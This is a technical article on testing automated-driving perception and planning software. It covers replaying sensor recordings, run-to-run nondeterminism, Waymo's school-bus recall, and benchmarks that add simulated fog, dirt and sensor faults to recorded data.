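| Number of parallel tests | As many as there are computers | One per control unit |
| Can also reveal | – | Overload, late results and faults at the connections |
| ASAM prefers it for | Early functional testing | Later functional tests and robustness in varied traffic |

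A library of 1,000 clips lasts about five and a half hours, so one control unit can replay it overnight. A hundred computers running at the same speed need less than four minutes, which is fast enough to test every change a programmer makes. But software replay on a faster computer can pass a version that is too slow for the car. If version 8 needs 120 milliseconds per image on the car's processor and a new image arrives every 83 milliseconds, it falls further behind with each image.

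### Where the recorder taps the data

Each stage between the scene and the steering discards information, and replay can test only the stages after the point in the pipeline where the data was recorded.

A camera's image processor turns the sensor's raw values into a colour picture. It reduces noise, adjusts colours and brightness, and usually helps set the exposure time for the next image. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel with an exposure time of 10 milliseconds and the first outdoor images come out white. A new exposure algorithm would have switched to 1 millisecond sooner. It can choose that setting during replay, but the next recorded image still has the old exposure. The test therefore can't show whether the new algorithm would have made a pedestrian outside the tunnel visible.

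Raw recordings let a team test new noise reduction or colour correction, but they are less useful for testing new exposure control, because the old algorithm had already set the exposure time when the sensor collected the light. A pixel that reached its maximum value could have received just enough light to do so or ten times as much.

One way round this is to record each scene at several exposure times, a technique that photographers call bracketing. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) describes an emulator that computes an image for any realistic exposure time from such a series. If $f$ is the function by which the camera converts collected light into pixel values, then an image $I_s$ with exposure time $t_s$ gives the image for another time $t$ as

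$$I_t = f\left(\frac{t}{t_s}\, f^{-1}(I_s)\right)$$

The inverse function recovers the light, the fraction scales it, and $f$ turns the result back into pixel values. *Exposing the Unseen* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, checked the emulated images against five sequences of 1,000 real images of static scenes, with exposure times from 20 microseconds to 50 milliseconds. Scaling the brightness does not change motion blur, so a moving cyclist looks sharper in an emulated long exposure than in a real one.

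**Compression** raises the same problem. Video compression saves space by discarding small differences, such as the 3 brightness levels that separate the coat from the hedge in fog. In replay, a detector can then miss a pedestrian it would have found on the road. Compression can also copy unchanged parts of one image into the next, which removes the sensor noise that distinguishes a working camera from a frozen one, so a freeze check could raise false alarms in replay. Lossless compression avoids both problems but saves much less space.

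A **new sensor model** makes an existing library of recordings less useful. If the new camera has twice the resolution in each direction, a pedestrian 50 m away is 22 pixels wide instead of 11. A team can shrink the new images to imitate the old camera, but it can't recover detail that the old camera never captured. Similarly, if a lidar recording holds only the strongest echo of each pulse, the team can't use it to test how software that uses the last echo would have coped with fog. The old clips still test the planner and other later stages, as long as the team remembers that the detector is working on unfamiliar images.

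### A lane change that never happened

Some teams convert recordings into a description of the scene, including each vehicle's path, and simulate the drive again. This makes the scene easy to vary, but an experiment at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW shows that the conversion can cause problems.

*Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (Wagner, Groh and colleagues, 2019) compares a real drive with a simulation of the same scene. A prototype was driving at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane when another car cut in from the left and braked, and the prototype braked behind it. Satellite positioning accurate to 1 cm provided the ground truth. In the simulation, the same driving function reacted about a second earlier and changed lanes to the left. The calculated accident risk was less than a tenth of that of the real drive.

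The prototype's sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 m too far away. At 100 km/h that accounts for only 0.05 seconds. The rest came mainly from a delay in the measured speed and heading, which the sensors had to calculate from changes in position. The measured speed therefore didn't match the measured positions. The conversion needed a consistent path, so it fitted a smooth curve to the positions and calculated the speed from that. This removed the delay, so the driving function detected the other car's braking sooner than it had on the road.

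Wagner and colleagues propose sensor models that would add the errors back by reproducing the offset, delay and noise for each type of scenario, based on test drives with reference instruments. They had not yet built these models, and their evidence comes from one cut-in manoeuvre. Their simulation also started from object positions rather than replaying camera or lidar data. Still, the mechanism applies to any processing that removes errors from a recording. A replay has to preserve the delays and contradictions in the data that the software received on the road.

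### The same recording, different results

Two runs on the same unaltered recording can give different results. Much of the recent research on this concerns Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), widely used software that passes messages between the parts of a robot or automated vehicle.

**Message order** is one reason repeated runs can differ. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detected objects. In one run, the detector finishes image 3 just before the planner starts. In another, it takes slightly longer, so the planner uses the objects from image 2. If the command based on image 2 causes a fault, the fault may not appear when the team repeats the test.

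Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured the effect in a benchmark that imitates the structure of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The benchmark's planner receives six kinds of message. For 12 of the 15 possible pairs, the share of cases in which one message came before the other varied by more than ten percentage points across 20 runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed between runs. The average time from lidar to control command also varied from 3 to 87 milliseconds between runs, because two timers started with a different offset each time. The components only did dummy arithmetic, so the benchmark can't show how often such differences change what a car does.

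**Thread scheduling** can make replays of the same recording differ, because the operating system decides which waiting task runs next. It also affects which **data is dropped**. Network packets can get lost, and a program that is still busy may skip a waiting sweep when a newer one arrives. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) replayed a lidar recording from the KITTI driving dataset 100 times on each of several processors. The program under test, which estimates the car's path without a neural network, kept only the newest waiting sweep. One processor gave the same result every time. Two others gave noticeably different results from run to run, and on a slow ARM processor the program lost track of the car's position.

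**Processor arithmetic** can differ too. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A neural network adds millions of products, and different processors or libraries add them in different orders. On a graphics processor, the software usually fixes the order. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that some programs add partial results in whatever order the processor schedules them, so the same chip can give different results for the same input.

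Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small image classifier on 1,000 images with two calculation libraries on the same processor. With 32-bit numbers, the outputs differed on every image, but only after the fourth or fifth digit on average, and no predicted class changed. In a driving network, such a difference matters when a score lies close to a threshold. If two computers' scores differ by 0.00002 and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one score in 50,000 will fall on the other side of the threshold. A set of 1,000 clips, each with 240 images and 20 objects per image, contains 4.8 million scores, so about 100 detections would appear or vanish.

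When the network used 8-bit whole numbers, its outputs were identical on all the ARM processors tested. This result doesn't extend to the x86 processors common in data centres, some of which cap large intermediate sums. Even where 8-bit results are repeatable, they differ from the 32-bit results of the original network, so if the car runs the 8-bit version, the team has to replay the recorded data through that version.

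Many driving networks keep a memory of earlier frames, so the result at second 9 of a recording can depend on whether the clip starts at second 0 or second 8. Suppose the network keeps 90% of its memory at each frame and takes 10% from the new one. At twelve frames a second, the starting state still accounts for about 10% of the memory after 22 frames, or nearly two seconds, and 1% after 44. Each clip therefore needs a lead-in that the team doesn't score, and the software has to clear the network's memory between clips so that one clip's result doesn't depend on which clip ran before it.

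### Fixing the order

Sagmeister and colleagues removed the variation by running all components in one process with a simulated clock. The clock moves forward only when every waiting task has finished, so even a slow processor skips no sweeps. Every run on every processor they tested gave an identical result. This makes software versions easy to compare, but it doesn't reveal whether a processor is too slow for the car. The tool can add artificial delays to imitate computing time, and hardware replay can measure the real delays.

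*Simulate, Validate, Repeat* (Phillips, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, describes a replay system with two modes. **Fixed-order replay** runs tasks in a strict sequence, which suits regression tests. **Reproduced-order replay** repeats the order in which the tasks originally ran, which suits investigating an incident. A central coordinator controls the order across the whole system, and the recorder can collect data from several control units at once.

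The two modes can produce different results for the same failure. If the car missed the pedestrian because the planner used image 2, a replay in fixed order that always supplies image 3 will pass. A replay in reproduced order should repeat the failure, provided the recorder logged when each task ran as well as the sensor data. But once programmers add or remove a task, the recorded order no longer matches the software exactly.

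Huang and colleagues avoid this conflict by fixing when each component reads and writes. In their example, a detector that receives an image at 30 milliseconds always publishes its result at 55 milliseconds, even if it finishes sooner. AUTOSAR, a standard for automotive software, already has such a rule. If the car follows the same timetable as the test, there is only one order to test. However, this adds delay because every result waits for its slot. When Teper and colleagues imposed a fixed order on their benchmark, the average time from lidar to command was 101 milliseconds in every run, longer than the highest average without a fixed order.

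A team can measure the remaining variation between runs by running the same version twice on the whole library. If 4 clips out of 1,000 change from pass to fail, then 4 such changes between one version and the next mean very little, while 30 would be worth investigating. Even ten runs of a single clip will miss a fault that appears in 10% of runs about a third of the time.

### From a field failure to a permanent test

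When a car makes a mistake on the road, engineers can turn the recording into a test for every later version of the software. They first replay it with the version that was in the car. If the mistake doesn't reappear, the recording lacks something or the replay has changed the timing, so a pass by a new version wouldn't show that the mistake was fixed. Once they can reproduce the mistake, they write down what the software should have done, fix the software and check that it now passes. They then add the recording to their test library, where it can reveal regressions even years later.

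Waymo has worked in roughly this way for years. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a Waymo replay of a junction where a car had mistakenly stopped for a pedestrian. The display shows the car running updated software, and a dashed outline shows what it originally did. According to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), Waymo automatically runs each release candidate on millions of miles of driving data, in both open and closed loop. Nobody can inspect that many results individually, so analysis programs search them for relevant cases.

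An open-loop clip keeps showing what the recorded car did, so the team should score only the new software's plan at the moment of the decision.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had stopped for such a bus and then driven around it, passing close to pupils getting off.

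In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour, a regression, to a software release of 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. A test of the prediction module alone might not have caught this error, because it arose from the interaction between the new predictions and the existing feature.

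The first known case happened on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January and said that they had continued after the update, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. According to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant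 the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Replaying the sensor data alone could not reproduce this case, because the assistant's answer was also an input.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether Waymo's fix was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

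Violations could have become rarer after the fix even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. The fix may also have corrected the fault it was meant for and left others in place. NHTSA wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The published record doesn't show how Waymo tested the fix or whether it replayed the original failures. The case therefore shows only that further failures can follow a fix, and it can't be used to judge replay testing.

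## Adding faults and weather to recorded data

A library of test recordings contains only the weather and faults that occurred during recording. If nobody recorded the dusk pedestrian in fog, replay can't show whether version 8 would detect her in fog. Engineers can instead add simulated fog to the clear recording. This is a **corruption**, a defined change to sensor data that imitates a fault or weather effect, usually applied at several severities.

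The engineers choose a corruption, such as fog, and a severity, such as a visibility of 50 m. Software alters the data from every sensor that fog would affect. The ground truth stays the same, because the pedestrian still steps off the kerb at second 9. The engineers run the network on the clear and altered clips and compare the scores. Everything else is identical, so the corruption accounts for the difference.

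The number of tests grows quickly. MSC-Bench, Hao and colleagues' set of altered nuScenes data, has 16 corruptions at three severities. Applying all of them to 1,000 clips of 20 seconds produces 48,000 clips, or about 267 hours of driving. Testing these on one control unit would take 11 days, compared with a single night for the original clips.

The alterations also have to match across sensors. Mud covers one camera, darkness affects all the cameras but not the lidar, and fog affects both cameras and lidar. If the software adds fog only to the images, a fusion network can rely on a perfect lidar scan and perform better than it would in real fog. MSC-Bench therefore uses the same visibility for images and lidar. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sets the two separately in its benchmark, RoboDriveBench. The lidar settings appear to correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150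 and 50 m, but the images get a preset fog strength of 1, 3 or 5 and a grey mask of 10, 30 or 50%. These image settings don't correspond to any distance, so there is no way to tell whether the camera and lidar data represent the same fog.

### Removing lidar beams

To imitate failed beams, the software has to know which beam measured each point. If the recording doesn't store this, the software can calculate the point's angle above or below the horizontal:

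$$\varphi = \arctan\frac{z}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the point's horizontal distances from the lidar and $z$ is its height relative to the lidar. Points from one beam share nearly the same angle. The software deletes every point from the chosen beams.

MSC-Bench removes 8, 16 or 20 beams from the 32-beam nuScenes lidar. It calls this corruption "cross sensor" because the result resembles a scan from a lidar with fewer beams. The effect also depends on which beams are removed. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit a pedestrian 50 m away. If the software removes every second beam, one of the two always remains. If it removes 16 beams at random, the chance of losing both is 16/32 × 15/31, or 24%. If it removes 20 at random, the chance is 38%.

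The same beams should be missing throughout a clip, since a broken beam doesn't recover in the next sweep. If the software picks new beams for every sweep, a network that uses earlier frames can fill in the gaps, which makes the test too easy.

Removing lidar points will leave some labelled boxes empty. A pedestrian whose box is empty is still in the scene, so the box should stay in the ground truth. If the scoring program discards empty boxes, the test no longer counts the people whom the fault hid from the lidar.

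### Shifting a calibration matrix

To imitate a camera that has turned in its mounting, the software changes only the stored calibration and leaves the images and lidar points alone. A matrix $T$ converts a lidar point into the camera's coordinates, using a rotation $R$ and a displacement $t$:

$$p_{\text{camera}} = T\,p_{\text{lidar}}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} R & t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a yaw error $\theta$, the software multiplies $T$ by a small extra rotation:

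$$T' = \begin{pmatrix} R_\theta & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} T, \qquad R_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & 0 & \sin\theta \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -\sin\theta & 0 & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

As in the earlier example of a misaligned camera, a rotation of 1° moves every lidar point near the centre of the image by about 20 pixels, however far away it is. A displacement of 10 cm moves a point by 23 pixels at a distance of 5 m but by only 2 pixels at 50 m, so rotation is the greater danger for distant pedestrians.

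At its three severity settings, MSC-Bench misaligns 20% of the data by 1°, 40% by 2° or 60% by 3°, so on average across the settings, 60% of the data remains correct. If the overall score were a weighted average of the scores on correct and misaligned data, a detector that kept only 30% of its score on misaligned data would keep 72% in this test. A slipped sensor bracket affects every frame, so the published figures probably understate its effect.

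Timing faults are also easy to imitate. Dong and colleagues pair one sensor's current data with the other's data from the previous moment. They could do this with nuScenes but not with the older KITTI data, which lack the timestamps needed. A team may be unable to imitate faults that depend on information the recorder didn't save.

### Putting fog into a lidar scan

There is no established standard for adding fog to lidar scans, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). It considers methods based on physics the easiest to interpret and control. Both MSC-Bench and RoboDriveBench use the method of Hahner and colleagues, which treats each lidar point as follows:

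1. It weakens the object's echo according to the distance and the density of the fog.
2. It calculates the strongest echo that the fog itself would send back along the same beam.
3. If the object's echo is stronger, the point keeps its position and gets a lower intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the software moves the point towards the car, to the distance of the fog echo.

In fog with a visibility of 50 m, an echo that would have an intensity of 60 in clear weather drops to about 5.4 if the object is 20 m away and about 1.6 if it is 30 m away. If the fog's own echo has an intensity of 3 and comes from 4 m away, the point at 20 m stays, but the point at 30 m moves to 4 m. A pedestrian at 30 m then loses a point, and the planner receives a false one just in front of the car.

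Another physical model mainly simulates the weakening of the lidar signal. It deletes points whose echo falls below the noise floor, the weakest signal the lidar can distinguish. For the same pedestrian, it leaves a gap but adds no false point. A network that brakes for false points might therefore pass a test with this model and fail with the other.

*Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) simulates rain and snow by placing drops or flakes at random and calculating their echoes. These echoes can displace an object's points, just as echoes from fog can.

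Severity levels can be misleading because they aren't evenly spaced. The fog levels in MSC-Bench are visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 m, at which an object 30 m away returns about 55%, 30% and 3% of its clear-weather light to the lidar. Hao and colleagues found that the detectors performed adequately at the first two levels but that performance dropped sharply at the third. This doesn't necessarily mean that the networks fail suddenly at some visibility between 150 and 50 m, because the last step cuts the returned light about tenfold, while each earlier step cuts it by roughly half.

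### Testing recordings that have no labels

These comparisons need ground truth, but most recordings from a fleet have no labels. **Metamorphic testing** replaces the label with a known relation between two outputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains the idea with the sine function. A tester may not know the correct value of sin(0.3), but sin(−0.3) must be its negative, so a program that breaks this rule has a bug.

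For a driving network, the tester can compare the steering angle $s$ for an image $x$ with the angle for the same image after a transformation $T$, such as added rain:

$$|s(T(x)) - s(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

The road bends the same way in the rain, so the steering angle should stay about the same. If the network steers 5° to the left on the clear image and 12° on the rainy one, it fails a test with a tolerance of 3°. This test doesn't require anyone to label either image.

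*DeepTest* (2017) applied this to neural networks for driving. Its transformations included changes in brightness and contrast, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It searched for transformed images that increased neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that respond strongly to at least one test image. Neuron coverage resembles code coverage in ordinary software and has a similar weakness, since a unit can respond strongly while the network gives the wrong answer.

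A metamorphic test only checks consistency, so a network that steers off the road on both the original and the altered image passes. The relation being tested can also be wrong. A car should slow down in thick fog, so a rule that expects the same speed would penalise the safer network. The method is most useful for searching a large unlabelled library for suspicious cases, which people can then examine.

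### Accuracy kept and accuracy left

With labelled data, a team can measure how much accuracy a corruption costs. Dong and colleagues call the lost share the **relative corruption error**:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{AP_{\text{clean}} - AP_{\text{cor}}}{AP_{\text{clean}}}$$

$AP_{\text{clean}}$ is the average precision on clean data, and $AP_{\text{cor}}$ is the average over the altered data. Hao and colleagues measure the share that remains, which they call the **resilience score**. For corruption $i$ at three severities $l$, it is

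$$\mathrm{RS}_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{i,l}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 0.70 on clean data to 0.42 in fog, and model B's falls from 0.60 to 0.39. B is more resilient because it keeps 65% of its accuracy, while A keeps 60%. But A is still more accurate in both conditions, so it is the better choice unless its particular errors are more dangerous. The share of accuracy kept is useful to A's developers because it shows that fog reduces their model's accuracy by a larger proportion than a competitor's.

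The choice of measure probably also explains why two benchmarks seem to disagree. In 2023, Dong and colleagues published nuScenes-C, with 27 corruptions at five severities, and found that robustness closely tracked accuracy on clean data. Hao and colleagues found no strong link. Dong and colleagues defined robustness as accuracy on altered data, which tends to be higher for a better detector, while Hao and colleagues used the share of clean accuracy that a detector kept on altered data. The detectors Hao and colleagues tested also had similar clean scores, between 69 and 74, which makes a link harder to find.

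### Ten networks under 16 corruptions

Liao and colleagues trace this kind of benchmark to ImageNet-C, a set of altered photographs for testing image classifiers. Robo3D applied the idea to lidar in 2023, and MultiCorrupt applied it to lidar-camera fusion in 2024. MSC-Bench tests six fusion detectors and four networks that build a map of lanes, road edges and crossings from sensor data. It includes six pairs of simultaneous camera and lidar faults. The last column of the table is the clean score multiplied by the share kept.

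| Network | Task | Clean score | Share kept | Average score on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | Detection | 72.9 | 67.2% | 49.0 |
| Is-Fusion | Detection | 74.0 | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| SparseFusion | Detection | 73.2 | 60.1% | 44.0 |
| TransFusion | Detection | 70.8 | 60.1% | 42.6 |
| DeepInteraction | Detection | 69.1 | 59.0% | 40.8 |
| BEVFusion | Detection | 71.4 | 54.9% | 39.2 |
| HIMap | Maps | 74.3 | 50.3% | 37.4 |
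| GeMap | Maps | 66.5 | 55.3% | 36.7 |
| MapTR | Maps | 62.5 | 55.9% | 34.9 |
| MBFusion | Maps | 66.1 | 50.8% | 33.6 |

The map-building networks are a real case of models A and B. Three reasonable measures of the same tests each rank a different network first. MapTR keeps the largest share of its accuracy. HIMap keeps the smallest share but has the highest average score on altered data. Hao and colleagues also report a relative resilience score, which divides each network's altered score by that of a baseline network, one corruption at a time. GeMap ranks first on this score, at 4.8% above the baseline MapTR, followed by HIMap at 4.3% above.

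The ranking also depends on the mix of corruptions. Without the six double faults, GeMap keeps the largest share of its performance, at 66%, while MapTR and HIMap are almost equal at 64%. MSC-Bench weights every corruption equally, though a car is likely to meet rain or fog far more often than a simultaneous failure of most of its cameras and half its lidar beams.

In snow, the detectors kept 72 to 83% of their scores, but the map-building networks kept only 20 to 24%. Hao and colleagues explain that snow obscures the road and reduces its lidar reflectance. A car in snow might therefore detect the vehicle ahead reliably but fail to locate the lane.

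Hao and colleagues' table shows that the detectors lost 28 to 38% of their scores when only cameras were lost, though they describe this effect as minimal. The detectors lost 52 to 70% when lidar beams were also removed.

BEVFusion's low position may be an error. It kept 30.25% of its score when lidar beams were removed, and exactly the same percentage when the cameras failed as well. When only the cameras failed, it lost more than a third of its score. These results are hard to reconcile, because cameras should matter more once the lidar is damaged. The other detectors' relative scores use BEVFusion as the baseline, so an error would affect those too.

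### Small path errors and more collisions

A planner can stay close to the recorded route on average and still hit something. RoboDriveBench tests end-to-end systems, including some built on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. For each corruption, it uses 5,689 frames from 250 altered nuScenes scenes. It measures the average distance between the planned path and the route driven, and how often the planned path would collide with something. Some of the results, averaged over three severities, are below.

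| Planner | Condition | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Clean | 0.66 m | 0.13% |
| UniAD | Fog | 0.81 m | 0.56% |
| VAD | Clean | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| VAD | Strong light | 0.74 m | 0.32% |
| VAD | Fog | 0.75 m | 0.30% |
| OpenEMMA | Clean | 0.95 m | 0.58% |
| OpenEMMA | Strong light | 1.08 m | 0.53% |

In strong light, VAD's path error rose by 3% and its collision rate by 45%. A path that runs 30 cm too far to the right adds little to the average error but can be enough to hit a parked car. Path error can also rise without making the driving less safe, as when the car brakes a little earlier than the human driver did.

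VAD's increase is based on few cases, because 0.22% of 5,689 frames is about 13. UniAD's increase in fog is larger, from roughly 7 to 32 cases per run, and much less likely to be chance. UniAD was better than VAD on clean data by both measures and worse in fog by both, so ranking the planners on clean data would have put the worse one for fog first.

OpenEMMA had the highest collision rate in the benchmark on clean data. Its rate fell slightly in strong light, which makes it look very robust on a relative scale, but at 0.53% it was still well above VAD's 0.32%.

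Missing answers can also flatter a planner. RoboDriveBench includes tests of text input, such as overheard conversation in the car. In that test, OpenEMMA gave no usable path in 2,919 cases, about half the total. The remaining paths had a collision rate of 0.55%, slightly below the clean 0.58%. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative collision rate by a penalty for invalid answers:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{clean}}}\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{n}\right)$$

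Here $c$ is the collision rate, $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of unusable answers and $n$ is the number of frames. OpenEMMA's result becomes 142% instead of about 95%. This penalty may still be too small, because the score of a planner that gave no usable answers would at most double.

Averaging over severity levels can hide a sudden failure. Liao and colleagues' own planner, RoboDriveVLM, had a collision rate of 0.14% on clean data and an average of 0.25% in darkness. The rate stayed at 0.14% at the first two levels of darkness and rose to 0.46% at the third. The three separate rates are far more useful than the average for deciding whether the car may drive at night.

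Liao and colleagues also adapted their planner to each corruption with 32 samples before the test. This lowered the collision rate in strong light from 0.16% to 0.13%, though the path error rose slightly. Because the planner had samples of each corruption in advance, the gain doesn't show how it would perform when a fault starts without warning.

### Photographs of dirt laid over clean images

Dirt has such varied shapes that photographs can be more useful than formulas. In June 2026, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, used ready-made transparent overlays of fingerprints, handprints, frost and mud, all photographed through a real camera. For most of them, the software mixes each pixel of the clean image $I$ with the overlay $O$ according to the overlay's opacity $a$:

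$$I' = (1 - a)\,I + a\,O$$

Where the mud is opaque, $a$ is 1 and the scene disappears. For handprints, the software instead adds the overlay's brightness to the image to imitate the bright haze of grease on a lens.

The experiment compared an end-to-end planner with a version that also receives stored street-level images of the route ahead. The score, out of 100, rewards progress and penalises collisions, driving off the road and similar failures.

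| Overlay | Planner alone | With stored street images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

With heavy mud, the planner alone lost 53% of its score, and the version extended with stored images lost 33%. The stored images can show a stop sign hidden by the mud, but not a pedestrian who is crossing now. With frost, both versions lost over a fifth of their scores, so the stored images hardly helped.

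An overlay reproduces the real outline and texture of the dirt but not all of its effects on light. For example, a water drop distorts the view behind it, which blending two images can't reproduce. Five overlays also cover very few of the patterns that winter driving can leave on a lens.

### Right answers with the wrong confidence

A corrupted image can also change how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. In October 2026, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, put questions about driving scenes to five vision-language models. They added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches to the images and measured three things:

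- accuracy, the share of correct answers,
- calibration, or whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time,
- discrimination, or how well an uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is chance.

They measure calibration by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

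$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

On 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30% and raised its calibration error from 50% to 63%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed at about 92%, so a planner that relied on this confidence would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

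In glare, the uncertainty score of DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained for driving questions, became less useful for deciding which answers to reject. Its discrimination fell from 61.6% to 54.9%, even though the model's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 36.4% and its calibration error fell slightly. Reporting only accuracy and calibration would have made this look like a small improvement.

On another set, with questions from French driving theory tests, the corruptions changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. With 1,000 questions, chance can shift a score by one or two points. The small change may also mean that a model relied little on the image, since an earlier benchmark found that such models rely heavily on the wording of a question when the image is poor. Asking the same questions with a blank image would help show whether this is the case. The smallest of the four sets has 50 questions, so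 one answer there changes the score by two points.

The study also simulates fog simply, by laying a patchy white haze of 40 to 80% opacity over the picture regardless of distance. In real fog, a car 5 m ahead stays clear while one 100 m ahead disappears. The test therefore measures sensitivity to haze, but it is little help in estimating the distance at which a model would stop detecting a pedestrian.

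### Do artificial corruptions predict real ones?

A network could pass every artificial test and still fail in real fog, an objection raised almost as soon as the method appeared. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that DeepRoad's developers argued that DeepTest's filters couldn't simulate complex weather, and used a generative network to create the test images instead.

However, Hahner and colleagues found that detectors trained on lidar scans with simulated fog performed significantly better in real fog, which suggests that the simulated fog has something in common with real fog. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a gap between artificial and real bad weather but report that their detectors performed consistently on both.

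In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly compared how detectors perform on real and simulated anomalies. They drove about 700 km in Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two radars. They recorded 2,206 frames in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow and 1,604 in fog, along with strong light, tunnels and misalignment caused by bumps. They trained the detectors on clear recordings, then tested them on the real anomalies and on clear recordings altered with the software behind nuScenes-C, MultiCorrupt, *Robo3D* and, for images only, RoboDepth.

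The table gives the average precision for cars. The ranges leave out entries that appear to come from unaltered data, which the last row shows separately.

| Condition | Lidar, real | Lidar, artificial | Camera, real | Camera, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–25.6 | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–22.7 | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
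| Probably unaltered | – | 33.2 | – | 38.8 |

The real and artificial frames come from different drives, and the last row shows how much that matters. This difference may explain why artificial weather seems too harsh for lidar and artificial fog far too mild for cameras. The lidar score of 33.20 appears five times in Wang and colleagues' results. Two of these entries are for *Robo3D* in strong light and in tunnels, which they did not use *Robo3D* to simulate, so 33.20 is very probably the score on the clear recordings.

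If so, the lidar detector did much better in real snow than on the clear recordings used for the simulation, so the snowy drives must have been easier in some other way. The lidar figures then can't show whether the artificial snow was too harsh.

The camera result in fog is harder to dismiss. The camera detector scored only 7.9, but the lidar detector scored 37.6 on the same foggy drives, so the scenes were probably not unusually difficult. The artificial fog was probably much milder than the real fog. Darkness may have contributed, since 41% of the real frames were taken at night. Wang and colleagues do not report measured visibility, so the method may be sound but the simulated fog too light.

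They count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one. By this rule, the lidar data, which were probably unaltered, are a good simulation of strong light, with a score of 33.2 against 31.1 for the real data. Two datasets can produce similar scores for different reasons, so a better comparison would also check whether the network misses the same kinds of object at the same distances.

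The misalignment results suggest a problem with the labels. The lidar detector scored 40.2 on the real cases and between 3.7 and 6.8 on the artificial ones, although it uses no camera that it could be misaligned with. For the artificial cases, the software rotated and shifted the lidar points. If the labels stayed in place, the scoring program would have counted correctly detected cars as errors. In the real recordings, the annotators drew the labels on the lidar points, so the labels were misaligned by the same amount as the points. These figures come from a May 2025 preprint. The tables may differ in the peer-reviewed version, which Wang and colleagues published that December.

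Part of the gap comes from effects that these corruptions cannot imitate. They can add falling snow, but showing how snow on the ground changes a street requires rendering the scene.

Artificial corruptions are most reliable for comparing versions of one network. If version 8's score drops twice as much as version 7's in the same artificial fog, the engineers have found a regression worth investigating, even if the fog isn't quite realistic. The score doesn't predict performance on a foggy road. To estimate that, the team needs at least a small set of real fog recordings with measured visibility. It can then check whether the artificial fog ranks the versions in the same order as real fog.

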